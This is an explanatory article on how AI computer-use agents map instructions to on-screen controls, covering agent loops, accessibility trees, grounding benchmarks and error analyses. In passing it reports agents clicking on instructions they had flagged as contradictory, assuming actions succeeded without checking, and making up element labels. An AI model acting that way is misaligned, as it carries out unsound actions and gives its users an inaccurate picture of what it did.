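# How AI agents match natural-language instructions to controls on a screen

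## From an instruction to one control on the screen

GUI grounding is the step in which an AI agent turns a natural-language instruction into an action on one control in a graphical user interface (GUI). A control, or element, is any part of the interface that a user can read or operate, such as a button, text field, checkbox or menu item. Agents that operate software as a person does, by viewing the screen and using a mouse and keyboard, need this step before almost every click.

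A user might tell an agent to "save the document" in a text editor. The toolbar has a Save icon, a picture of a floppy disk with no text beside it, and the File menu has a Save item. Saving a document for the first time opens a dialog with a file name field and two buttons, Save and Cancel. Three controls therefore fit the instruction, but they are not all visible at once, and the right one depends on what has already happened.

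### One cycle of the agent

A computer-using agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The model never touches the computer itself. In the setup that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes for developers, the program receives the model's requests, carries them out on a real or virtual machine, and returns the results. For the text editor, one cycle goes like this:

1. The program captures the screen and sends the picture to the model with the instruction.
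2. The model decides on a step. The document has unsaved changes, so the step is to click the Save icon.
3. The model finds the target. The icon's centre lies, say, 52 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 72 from the top.
4. The program moves the mouse there and clicks.
5. The program captures the screen again. A dialog has opened, so the cycle starts over, and the target is now the Save button in the dialog.

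The loop in OpenAI's *Computer use* is nearly the same, and it ends when the model stops returning actions. *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk* (Wu and Yang, 2026) divides the work of these agents into observation, grounding, planning, memory, execution and verification.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present *OSWORLD*, a test environment where agents work in real applications on a virtual machine. They describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step without seeing everything. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and issues an action $a_t$, and a transition function $T$ gives the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. "Partially observable" fits the editor because a screenshot does not show what is inside the closed File menu or whether the file on disk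 is up to date.

According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the screen again, so the company advises developers to ask it for a screenshot and an explicit judgement of the result after each step. Claude can also return several actions at once, such as a click, some text to type, and a screenshot. The program then runs them in order and stops at the first failure. A click on the wrong control doesn't stop the program, because the click itself succeeded, so the text goes into whatever the click selected.

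Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *CUA-Skill* that a desktop agent has to repeat grounding after every change on the screen, and that small errors quickly grow into failures of the whole task. For example, an agent that hits the right control on 95% of clicks would complete a ten-click task about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), assuming that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one.

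### What counts as finding the control

GUI grounding takes an instruction $q$ and an observation $o$ of the interface. The observation may be a screenshot, a machine-readable description of the interface's structure, or both. The output $g(q, o)$ is an identifier for one element, a point on the screen, or a box around the element.

*Mapping natural language commands to web elements* (Pasupat, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as selecting the one element that a command describes from a web page's elements $e_1, \ldots, e_k$, so the output is an element's identifier. In *GoClick* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the model takes a screenshot and a phrase and predicts either the corners of the target's bounding box, which is the rectangle that encloses it, or the centre of that box. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same task as a probability, $p(y \mid s, x)$,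 where $y$ is a location, $s$ the screenshot and $x$ the description of the element.

Success means acting on the intended element. For an identifier this is a plain comparison. For a point $(x, y)$ and a correct box with corners $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, the usual test is

$$x_1 \le x \le x_2 \quad \text{and} \quad y_1 \le y \le y_2 .$$

Suppose the Save icon fills the box from (40, 60) to (64, 84). A click at (45, 80) works as well as one at the centre. A click at (67, 72) misses by three pixels, and if a Print icon is there, the editor opens the print dialog.

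Under this definition, a choice can be an error even if it does what the user wants. If the intended element is the Save icon, choosing Save in the File menu is an error, although it would save the document just as well. Whoever writes the test decides whether to accept both.

The instruction that reaches this step is often narrower than what the user typed. If the user asks to save the document, the phrase to match to a control may be "the Save icon in the toolbar". Li, Chen and Zhang distinguish phrases that refer to an element by its position, appearance, function or a mixture of these. For example, "the icon at the top left", "the floppy disk" and "the button that stores the file" can all refer to the same 24-by-24-pixel icon.

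### One button, described three ways

On the screen, the dialog's Save button is a patch of coloured pixels, and a viewer has to infer that it is a button from its shape, text and position. The software behind the picture usually holds more information about it. If the editor runs in a browser, the browser turns the page's code into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of objects for all the elements, attributes and pieces of text on the page. MDN's *Accessibility tree* explains that the browser then uses the DOM to build a second tree, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar tools. Each entry in this tree has a name, a description, a role (what kind of thing it is) and a state, and often indicates what a user can do with it.

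For the Save button, with invented values, the sources look like this:

| Source | What it holds for the Save button |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | A blue rectangle, 88 by 32 pixels, with the white letters "Save" |
| DOM | `<button id="save-btn" class="primary">Save</button>`, inside the node for the dialog |
| Accessibility tree | Role: button. Name: Save. State: focusable. Bounds: left 912, top 604, width 88, height 32 |

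The browser calculates each element's position when it lays out the page. The position isn't in the DOM markup, but a program can get it from the browser. Pasupat and colleagues, for instance, stored the geometry of every element alongside the DOM, so their model received a link labelled "Tip Us" as its text, its attributes and a location of (0.53, 0.08), in fractions of the page's width and height.

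Programs outside the browser get accessibility information through an interface provided by the operating system. *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2022), a draft from the web standards consortium W3C, lists what these interfaces carry: role, name, value and position, temporary states such as "pressed" or "focused", events, possible actions, relations such as parent and child, and text. The main interfaces differ in ways that affect developers who build on them.

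- On Windows, Microsoft UI Automation represents every element of an application as a node in a tree. Other programs can search the tree and operate the controls through it.
- On Linux desktops, applications publish their information through one interface, ATK, and a desktop service called AT-SPI collects it and passes it on. An agent reads AT-SPI.
- The macOS Accessibility API keeps an element's name in one property (AXTitle) if the name is visible on the screen, and in another (AXDescription) if it is not. A program that reads only AXTitle would find the dialog's Save button by name and miss the floppy-disk icon.
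- On Android, the corresponding tree is the view hierarchy, which Li, He and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, compare to the DOM of a web page. In the collection of Android screens they used, each object has a name, a type and a bounding box.

The accessibility interfaces exist for assistive technology, above all screen readers for blind users. Developers provide roles and names with those users in mind, if at all, and an agent receives only the ones they provide.

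Current products offer both routes. OpenAI gives developers one set of tools that works with screenshots and mouse actions, and another that reads the page and returns a list of elements. In the sample code for the second, a button labelled "Create badge" has the reference "save", and the model clicks it by giving that reference instead of a position. Some methods combine the two, such as drawing numbered boxes over a screenshot so that the model can answer with a number.

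### From web elements to screenshots

Research on this task began before the models that now perform it existed. In 2018 Pasupat and colleagues collected 51,663 commands, each referring to one element on one of 1,835 web pages, and paid the writers a bonus for avoiding the element's own wording. The commands were about four words long, and the average page had 1,051 elements to choose from. Their best model picked the right element in just under 59% of cases, against about 37% for a plain keyword search. Two years later Li and colleagues moved from single commands to whole instructions for Android phones. One model extracted the phrase that described each action, and a second matched the phrase to an object in the view hierarchy. Together they got the complete sequence of actions right for 70.59% of 187 instructions from Google's help pages for its Pixel phones. *Enabling Conversational Interaction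 with Mobile UI using Large Language Models* (2022) replaced such purpose-built models with a general language model. The prompt contained the screen written out as HTML, one worked example and an instruction, and the model returned the identifier of an element. Although it had not been trained for the task, it completed 31.67% of sequences on the same phone instructions, well below the trained system's result.

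All of these systems chose from a list that the software supplied. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues argued against depending on such a list because many desktop and iOS applications do not provide one, and because the list is long and leaves out layout and images. Their model, SeeClick, received only the screenshot and the instruction and returned a position on the screen. On a new test of about 1,200 instructions, it placed 53.4% of its clicks inside the box around the right control, compared with 16.2% for GPT-4V, then a leading general model. General models soon caught up on the basic skill. When Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison singled out its ability to return coordinates on a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models had lacked.

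### Wrong step or wrong control

An agent's planner decides what to do next, and its grounder finds where on the screen to do it. One model may do both jobs, as in the cycle above, or they can be two models on two machines. Li, Chen and Zhang paired GPT-4o in the cloud, as planner, with their own grounder of 230 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone. The pair completed more steps correctly than GPT-4o did alone.

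The planner and the grounder fail in different ways. If the agent decides to close the editor before saving, the error is the planner's, even if the click lands accurately on the close button. If the agent decides to click Save in the dialog but the click lands on Cancel, the error is the grounder's. A record of clicks cannot distinguish the two, because a click on Cancel may result from a bad decision or an inaccurate click. Only the agent's stated intention can show which it was.

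Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, build their definition on this. They count a grounding error only if the model names the correct visible target in its written reasoning and its action still misses that target. If the model names another target, they count the error as a misunderstanding of the task or the screen. They had a language model apply these labels to runs of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and one run could receive several labels. Grounding errors appeared at a rate of 27.5% on OSWorld's desktop tasks and 70.0% on a sample of 50 web tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to layout, because web pages crowd many small targets together while desktop programs hide their commands in menus. Counting the two kinds of error separately is useful because one can fall while the other rises. When the agent also received full screenshots from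 earlier, similar tasks, misunderstandings of the task on OSWorld fell from 82.6% to 75.0%, but grounding errors rose to 36.1%.

According to *BEAP-Agent* (2026), poor grounding was the main cause of failure in early agents, but weak planning has since replaced it. In 2024, Xie and colleagues named grounding as one of the two main weaknesses of the best agent they tested, along with poor knowledge of how the applications work. That agent completed 12.24% of their tasks, while people completed about 72%.

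Grounding errors still occur when models receive both the screenshot and the structure. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) followed eight blind people who used an agent for their everyday desktop work over three weeks, then ran the same 1,258 commands through four more models. All five models received both inputs, and grounding errors appeared in 22.6% of the unsuccessful runs (789 of 3,489). This percentage is not comparable with that of Choi and colleagues, because it also counts cases where the model made up a control. For example, when asked to protect a Word document with a password, a model looked for the command under the Home tab, when it was under Review. The stricter definition used by Choi and colleagues would not count this as a grounding error, because the model was aiming at something that was not there.

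The two kinds of error also differ in how hard they are to repair. *Plover* (2026), a study of people steering agents by editing their plans, includes a dozen cases of misperception or failed grounding in which the agent picked the wrong element although its intention was right. One targeted correction usually fixed local errors like these. An early mistake in the plan was much harder to repair once it had spread through the steps that depended on it.

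## Why the right control is hard to identify

To carry out "click the Save icon", a grounder has to associate a floppy disk with saving, distinguish that 24-pixel picture from the other icons in the toolbar, and return coordinates inside it. It can fail at any of these steps, and a wrong click alone doesn't reveal which one. The remedy depends on the step that failed, since a sharper picture does little for a grounder that hasn't learned what the icon means, and poor perception is unlikely to improve much with a clearer instruction.

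### Ways of referring to a control

Besides a control's position, appearance or function, an instruction can give its text, or only the user's intent. Each kind leaves the grounder something different to work out:

| The instruction gives | Example for the Save icon | What the grounder has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Click Save" | Where the word is on the screen, which fails for an icon without a label |
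| Appearance | "Click the floppy disk" | Which small picture shows a floppy disk |
| Position | "Click the icon to the right of Open" | Where Open is, and what lies next to it |
| Function | "Click the button that stores the file" | Which picture stands for that function |
| Intent | "Make sure I don't lose my changes" | Which function serves the purpose, and which picture stands for it |

The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) uses the last four kinds to generate training instructions because people switch among them, picking the most informative. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models do best with text on OSWorld-G, a set of 564 instructions for screenshots of desktop software that the paper introduces.

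Agents find a control much less reliably from its position than from its name. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and generated two instructions for each. One named the target ("Click on 'Submit' button") and the other located it by its nearest neighbour ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Three models of 7 billion parameters each hit 87% to 93% of the targets when given the name, but only 35% to 66% when given the neighbour. UI-TARS-1.5 had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 35.0%, although its developers had trained it specifically on interfaces. The general model it was built on reached 45.0% on the neighbour instructions.

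Position does help when added to other information. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDiag*, had GPT-5.2 write fuller instructions and tried them on seven models and five test sets. Average accuracy was 57.6% without the added descriptions, 62.6% with the target's position among its neighbours, 65.4% with its appearance, and 69.1% with both. Describing the target's function changed accuracy very little, and describing the user's goal lowered it slightly. GPT-5.2 wrote these descriptions with the target highlighted, so a planner that has to find the target itself would probably gain less.

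Instructions that name a control's function or the user's intent are difficult because they leave out what the control looks like. "Open the filter function for search settings" helps only someone who knows that a funnel means "filter". Xie and colleagues therefore rewrote every instruction in OSWorld-G so that it needs no knowledge of the software. This one became a request for the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. Most models improved on the rewritten instructions. JEDI-7B, which Xie and colleagues trained, scored 54.1% on the original instructions, and *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists its score on the rewritten ones as 63.8%. The screenshots were the same, so the model could already recognize the additional controls it found but had lacked a usable description of them.

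### One control, four wordings

The wording of an instruction affects where an agent clicks, even when the instruction contains all the necessary information. Shi and colleagues tested this with the rewritten OSWorld-G instructions. For each of the 564 elements, GPT-4o wrote three more versions of the instruction, with the same target and amount of detail but different words and sentence structure, for a total of 2,256 queries. People checked that all the versions were equivalent and unambiguous. The model being tested always returned its most likely answer, so random sampling could not cause differences between versions.

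The base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, is a small open model that takes both images and text. It grounded 73.4% of the elements under at least one wording, but only 56.0% under all four. In numbers of elements, that comes to:

| Result across the four wordings | Share | Elements (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 56.0% | 316 |
| Right with some wordings, wrong with others | 17.4% | 98 |
| Wrong every time | 26.6% | 150 |

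Qwen3-VL-4B scored 65.3% on the original wording. A model that always finds the same 65.3% of controls, however a user asks for them, would get this score, and it would need better visual perception or more knowledge of interfaces to improve. A model that can find every control, but only with about two wordings in three, would also get this score, but it would need to become less sensitive to phrasing. Qwen3-VL-4B is between these two cases. Its score overstates the share of controls it finds regardless of phrasing (56.0%) and understates the share it finds with at least one phrasing (73.4%).

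The screenshot must have been good enough for the 98 elements in the middle row, because the model found each control in the same image when the instruction was worded differently. Some of these hits may be luck, since the model had four attempts instead of one. The bottom row combines controls the model never found with instructions it should have declined. OSWorld-G includes 54 instructions that match nothing on the screen, and Qwen3-VL-4B correctly declined only 1.9% of them in their original wording. These instructions probably make up about a third of the 150 items in the bottom row. After training on varied wordings, the model that Shi and colleagues built still had a gap of 14.8 points.

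### Instructions that fit two controls, or none

Some instructions fit more than one control. Shi and colleagues give the example of a star that bookmarks a web page and another that follows a code repository. "Click the star" fits both. The fuller instructions, "Click star to save this page" and "Click the star to follow the repository", are also easy to confuse. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning gives this pair a score of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the first instruction and a correct paraphrase of it.

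A better model can't supply information missing from the instruction, so the agent has to ask the user. When Liu and colleagues replaced each instruction with "Click the correct interactive UI element on the screen for the task", every model's accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%, and the larger models lost almost all of their advantage. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of whole tasks on phones, AutoGLM, an agent that had no way to ask questions, completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions and none of those with ambiguous ones. Fairy, an agent that could ask, did better on the ambiguous tasks despite being weaker at carrying out clear ones.

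If no control fits the instruction, the agent should decline. OSWorld-G has 54 such items, including one that asks the agent to open Firefox on a screen with no Firefox icon. Most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2025 never declined on these items, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined on 38.9% of them. JEDI-7B declined on 7.4%, although its training data included more than 2.6 million examples of infeasible instructions. Those examples paired an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, and that mismatch is probably easier to notice than one missing icon on an otherwise suitable desktop. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) makes subtler items by changing one detail of a valid instruction, such as the control's position, style, text or type. An example would be "Click the green Save button" when the button is blue.

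Agents sometimes act on an impossible instruction even when they can recognise the problem. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested agents on two kinds of impossible instruction. Some contradict themselves, such as a request to click Delete in order to save a file, and others contradict the screen. GPT-5 got 76.2% of ordinary steps right but stopped at only 4.4% of the first kind and 1.1% of the second. When the prompt told it to check first whether the instruction was feasible, those two stopping rates rose to 50.6% and 48.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary steps. GPT-5 could evidently recognise many of the conflicts but, without that prompt, acted anyway. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then clicked. The same prompt barely helped AgentCPM-GUI, a specialised phone agent, which still stopped at less than 1% of each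 kind.

A stricter check catches more infeasible instructions but can also refuse feasible ones, a trade-off that *MEGA-GUI* (2025) describes. OSWorld-G has 510 feasible items and 54 infeasible ones, so a check that wrongly refused 10% of the feasible items would lose 51 correct answers, nearly as many as the 54 it could gain at most.

### How a screen differs from a photograph

An older task in computer vision is to find an object in a photograph from a description such as "the dog on the left", where the dog is large and looks different from everything else in the picture. Li and colleagues, in their work on GoClick, point out that screenshots have a higher resolution and contain many elements that each occupy less of the image. Controls also resemble each other, so their surroundings often distinguish them better than their appearance does. Wang and colleagues describe a model that confused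 the formula bar in Google Sheets with the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

Only convention connects a floppy disk icon with saving, a gear with settings or a funnel with filtering. The same icon can also do different things on different screens. *HATS* (2026) describes a "+" button that creates a folder in one place and adds a contact in another. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with high-resolution screenshots of professional software, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B hit 82.4% of text targets but only 50.2% of icons. On the more ordinary screens of ScreenSpot-v2, the figures were 97.6% and 92.8%. Icons in professional software are both smaller and less familiar, so this comparison can't separate poor perception from missing knowledge of what the icons mean.

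When every row of a table has an identical Delete button, only the rest of the row shows which one is meant. Xie and colleagues include the instruction "Click on the quantity of product in 12/12/14 16:35". To follow it, a model has to find the row by its time and the column by its heading. JEDI-7B clicked the right cell, but the model it was based on did not. For *IGG* (2026), a test in which the target is at first out of sight or blocked, annotators add a cue such as an author or document title whenever several elements share a label.

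**Dense toolbars.** Crowding makes a control harder to identify even when the control stays the same size. When Liu and colleagues placed unrelated screens around an unchanged screenshot, most models became less accurate.

**Hidden controls.** The right control may appear only after a click, a scroll or a movement of the mouse. In *IGG*, for example, an agent might be told to find Kai in a list of direct messages when Kai's name is further down the list, out of view. Qwen3-VL succeeded in 30.8% of the 601 tasks. When it was given the necessary procedure, it succeeded in 56.9%, so many of its failures came from not working out the procedure. But in eight tasks where something movable covered the target, it failed every time even with the procedure, while a version with additional training solved five without it.

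The right action can depend on a control's current state. "Turn on Wi-Fi" calls for a click if the switch is off and no action if it is on, because a click would then turn Wi-Fi off. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) paired phone switches with instructions to turn them on or off, so that leaving the switch alone was right half the time. All the agents were biased towards clicking. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave exactly the right action in less than 40% of cases. Prompting open models to pay attention to the state did not fundamentally improve their results, but training models to identify the current state, identify the desired state and compare the two raised accuracy by more than 30 points. The test's labels are imperfect, since a manual check of 200 items found 91% of the recorded states correct.

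### Right in words, wrong on the screen

When a click was needed in the test with switches, the three general models chose to click nearly every time but hit the switch only about 20% of the time.

A model can name the Save button and still click Cancel, because the name and the coordinates are separate parts of its answer and may not match. Wang and colleagues found several versions of this error when they reviewed failed attempts. Sometimes the model named the right element in its reasoning but made up the coordinates, and sometimes it identified the element but clicked slightly outside it. Models also clicked the label "First Name" instead of the empty field below it, apparently because the label matched the words of the instruction.

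More reasoning in words doesn't reliably help. It narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap between naming and neighbour instructions from 63.3 to 48.7 points, but it made GTA1, which was trained to return coordinates directly, less accurate in every condition.

A model may also be able to produce the right point but fail to choose it. Liu and colleagues drew eight random answers per instruction from each of four models. When they counted an instruction as solved if any of the eight points hit the target, accuracy was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher than with the model's single most likely answer. Choosing the point closest to all the others gave almost none of this gain, changing accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points. The right point often appeared only once or twice among the eight, so this method favored the more numerous wrong points. The accuracy from counting any hit among the eight includes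 some lucky hits and is an upper limit for any method of choosing among them.

### Finding the cause of a wrong click

A developer can narrow down the cause of an error by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If the click is then right, the likely problem was | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the target's appearance and position in the instruction | Knowledge | Let a stronger model rewrite instructions first |
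| Enlarge the area around the target and keep the instruction | Perception | Zoom in before clicking |
| Draw several answers and check whether any of them hits | Output | Add a reliable way to choose among answers |

Describing where to look can also help perception, since it makes a small icon easier to find. Liu and colleagues cropped the screenshot around the target, which corrected 24.1% of errors and made only 1.3% of correct answers wrong. However, they placed the crop using the target's known location, which an agent in use wouldn't have. A model that tends to click near the middle would also do better on these crops. Accuracy fell again when the crop became very tight, so that tendency can't fully explain the improvement.

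*AdaZoom-GUI* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two remedies without giving away the location. Its 4-billion-parameter grounder scored 61.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The score rose to 69.7% when a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, rewrote the instructions, for example changing "launch a new file explorer" to a request to click the "New Window" option. Zooming in on small targets raised the score to 70.6%, and both remedies together raised it to 76.8%. The combined gain of 15.2 points was close to the sum of the separate gains, 17.1 points, so the two remedies mostly corrected different errors. When the larger model did the clicking itself, it scored only 65.6%, less than the small grounder scored with the rewritten instructions.

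## Selecting a control by its identifier

An agent that can read an interface's structure can select a control without working out where it is on the screen. The model chooses a control from the software's list and returns its identifier, and the program around the model then finds and operates that control. This prevents clicks that land just outside a control, because the program has the control's exact bounds. However, the model can only choose controls that are on the list.

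### From the tree to the click

Suppose the agent has clicked the Save icon in the text editor and the dialog has opened. The next instruction is "click Save in the dialog". The procedure goes like this:

1. The program reads the structure, here the browser's accessibility tree.
2. It drops irrelevant nodes, such as invisible elements and containers that exist only for layout.
3. It gives each remaining element an identifier and remembers which element the identifier stands for.
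4. It writes the elements out as text (serialization) and sends this list to the model with the instruction.
5. The model returns one identifier.
6. The program looks up the identifier and checks that the element still exists.
7. It operates the element, either with a native command such as "press" or by clicking the centre of its bounds.

The list in step 4 could look like this:

```
- toolbar
  - button "Open" [ref=e4]
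  - button "Save" [ref=e5]
- dialog "Save document"
  - textbox "File name" [ref=e14]
  - button "Save" [ref=e15]
  - button "Cancel" [ref=e16]
```

The model outputs "e15". The program takes the button's bounds from the accessibility tree (left 912, top 604, width 88, height 32) and clicks the centre, (912 + 44, 604 + 16) = (956, 620), so the model does not have to read or output coordinates.

The format follows Playwright, a Microsoft tool that lets a program control a browser. Playwright's version for language models returns a list in this format, and the model uses a reference such as "e5" to identify the box to type into.

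Serialization matters because a page's raw code is very long. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example page with 423 HTML elements. Its code takes up 186,490 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, while the screenshot takes up 1,445. The accessibility tree is much shorter than the code. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a report on running a commercial browser agent, shows a form field for a weight in kilograms that needs more than 100 lines of HTML. In the serialized accessibility tree, the same field is two short entries, a heading and a text box, with their names and states.

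### Native commands and synthetic clicks

A native command calls a function that belongs to the element, such as `element.click()` in a browser. Desktop accessibility interfaces offer similar actions. A synthetic click instead moves the mouse pointer to a position and presses the button there, as a user would. *Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei et al., 2024), a test of agents on data-engineering software, uses synthetic clicks. Its program translates an element's index, such as 34, into coordinates, and a Python library clicks there.

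A synthetic click and a native command can have different results even when the model has chosen the right element. A synthetic click goes to whatever is on top at that position, so a pop-up covering the button will receive it. A native command usually reaches the button anyway. This helps when the button is outside the visible part of the page, but it also lets an agent press a toolbar button behind an open dialog, which a user could not do. Native commands also fail on some controls. Vardanyan notes that a custom-built dropdown may not respond to the standard command for selecting an option, and the agent then has to click it open and click the option. A synthetic click on the centre of an element's bounding box can miss a link that wraps onto a second line, because the centre may be blank.

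Some agents get a list of elements with their positions and return coordinates instead of an identifier. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada et al., 2026) points out that a commonly used list format gives each element's top-left corner and size, so the model has to calculate where to click. The paper replaces these values with the element's centre.

With an identifier, the program can check a control's name and role before it acts. Vardanyan suggests using this for safety, for example by requiring explicit confirmation before a click on anything labelled "delete" or "refund". Identifiers also make it easy to send several actions at once, since the agent doesn't have to scroll to each field. In Vardanyan's test on a 28-field form, GPT-5.1 needed 10 calls and 104.5 seconds when it could group its actions, and 38 calls and 245.1 seconds when it filled in one field at a time.

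### Filtering and its ceiling

Even without invisible elements, a page can have hundreds of candidates. Many systems therefore also filter by relevance, which means guessing which elements the instruction could refer to and dropping the rest. If the filter drops the target, the model can't select it. Accuracy is therefore

$$A = r \times p,$$

where $r$ is the share of targets that the filter keeps and $p$ is the share of those that the model then picks correctly. If filtering keeps 90% of targets and the model picks correctly 95% of the time, accuracy is $0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, or 85.5%. A perfect model would still only reach 90%.

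Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) filter a page's elements in two stages in *Mind2Web*, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Simple rules first remove elements that are invisible or carry little meaning. This cuts the average page from 1,135 elements to 580 and keeps 94.7% of the target elements in the training data. A small language model then scores each remaining element against the task and the previous actions, and the 50 highest-scoring elements go to a larger model. These 50 include the target in 88.9% of cases on websites from the training data, 85.3% on new websites, and 85.7% in new subject areas.

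The larger model sees these candidates in groups of five, each with a "None" option. The elements it selects go into new groups until one is left or the model has rejected them all. The best version picked the right element in 55.1% of steps on familiar websites. Dividing this by the ceiling of 88.9% gives a $p$ of about 62%, so the final choice caused far more errors than the filter did. Some were planning errors, because the model received only the overall task and had to work out the next step itself. The "None" option caused others. GPT-3.5 picked the right element only about 20% of the time, and Deng and colleagues found that it tended to choose "None" on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page.

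Keeping more candidates raises $r$, but it can lower $p$ because the model has more wrong options to reject. Small pages may not need relevance filtering at all. Khan and Khan (2026), in *Rank, Don't Regress*, tested 304 instructions on mobile pages from six Urdu news sites. The median page view had 25 visible clickable elements, and the target was always among the visible elements, so $r$ was 100%. A ranker with 279 million parameters picked the right element 73.4% of the time without a larger model. In Mind2Web, the same type of ranker was right only 21.6% to 26.8% of the time on its own. Page length is probably not the only reason for the difference in accuracy, because the Mind2Web ranker had to infer the next step from a general goal, while the Urdu instructions described the target.

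Filtering limits the agent less if the agent can request what was removed. In Vardanyan's system, a small, cheap model reads the full list and selects which parts to keep. For example, it might keep the first five of 50 similar products and the buttons for turning the page. The main model receives a note listing the missing references and can request them. On a long task, this reduced the main model's input from 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000. The agent made 34% more calls, partly to retrieve missing entries, but the total cost fell by 57%.

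### SeeAct and the gap to a human

Zheng and colleagues separated the errors of this step from those of planning. Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, a model from 2023, so its success rates are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a car rental site. Zheng and colleagues then compared three ways of getting from this description to an HTML element:

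- **Element attributes:** The model states the target's text and type, and a program searches the DOM for a match. If several elements match, the model chooses among them.
- **Textual choices:** The model receives the HTML text of the candidates as a multiple-choice question, in groups of 17, with an option for "none".
- **Image annotation:** The program draws a box and a label for each candidate on the screenshot, and the model returns a label.

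For comparison, people read the model's descriptions and selected the elements it meant. The table shows the share of steps with both the right element and the right operation, on 30 Mind2Web tasks per column:

| Who or what finds the element | Familiar websites | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Image annotation | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
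| Textual choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Searching by attributes failed because many elements have no text, or their text is in a neighbouring element. Textual choices and image annotation both used the top 50 candidates from the Mind2Web ranker, so they had the same maximum possible score. The 18 to 19 point difference between them must come from how the candidates were presented to the model and how it gave its answer.

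The best method was 20 to 32 points behind people. Filtering explains part of this gap, because people could select any element on the page. If the ranker keeps 88.9% of targets on familiar websites, filtering alone would lower the human result from 61.9% to about 55%. The remaining drop to 39.1% would then come from the model's choices among the candidates.

Zheng and colleagues also ran 90 tasks on live websites, where an agent can recover from a mistake or reach the goal by another route. SeeAct completed 37.8% of the tasks with textual choices and 51.1% when a person did the grounding, and the gap grew on longer tasks.

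### Numbered marks from the tree

SeeAct's image annotation is a form of numbered marks, also called Set-of-Mark, with the boxes taken from the DOM or the accessibility tree. The model can use the page's appearance and layout and still answer with an identifier. In the editor, it would see a box numbered 15 around the dialog's Save button and answer "15".

To see why this worked so poorly in SeeAct, Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps where GPT-4V had described the right action but returned the wrong element. In 54% of them, the target had no box or label, and the model made up a label instead of answering that there was none. In the other 46%, it found the target inside its box but gave the number of a different box.

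Numbered marks on a screenshot work better with a text list that uses the same numbers. Cao and colleagues turned the accessibility tree into a table with one row per element and a column for the element's number in the screenshot. On a subset of their tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 12.6% of the time with the tree alone, 11.4% with the tree and an unmarked screenshot, and 15.6% when the numbers linked each row to its element in the screenshot.

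An invented number is sometimes easy to catch. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the agent's code defines element 34 but then tries to click element 343. The code fails, and the program sends the error message back to the model. In a separate comparison, returning such messages raised the success rate from 11.4% to 13.6%. This check can't catch a wrong number that belongs to another element on the screen.

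### Marks from a screen parser

If the software provides no usable tree, a program can build a list from the screenshot. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, describe such a screen parser. It produces a marked screenshot and a text list in four steps:

1. A detection model draws boxes around icons and other controls. Lu and colleagues trained it on 67,000 screenshots of popular web pages, with the correct boxes taken from the DOM.
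2. Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text in images, finds the words on the screen and their boxes.
3. The parser merges the two sets, removes boxes that overlap by more than 90%, and numbers the rest. It places each number where it overlaps as little as possible with other boxes.
4. A captioning model writes a short description of what each icon does. Its training data consisted of 7,000 icons with descriptions from GPT-4o.

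The editor's toolbar has no text, so the detector would have to find the floppy disk and the captioning model would have to describe it as a save icon. The agent's model then receives the marked image and the list. *UI-E2I-Synth* (2025), which tests OmniParser among other systems, includes a prompt that instructs the model to give a brief analysis and then the number of the box to operate on.

The descriptions turned out to be important. Lu and colleagues wrote 112 simple instructions, such as "click on 'settings'", for marked screenshots in which the target always had a box. GPT-4V returned the right number for 70.5% of them from the image alone, and for 93.8% when it also had the text list. The number of boxes mattered as well:

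| Boxes on the screen | Image with marks only | Image with marks and text list |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 91.3% | 100% |
| 10 to 40 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| More than 40 | 62.0% | 90.0% |

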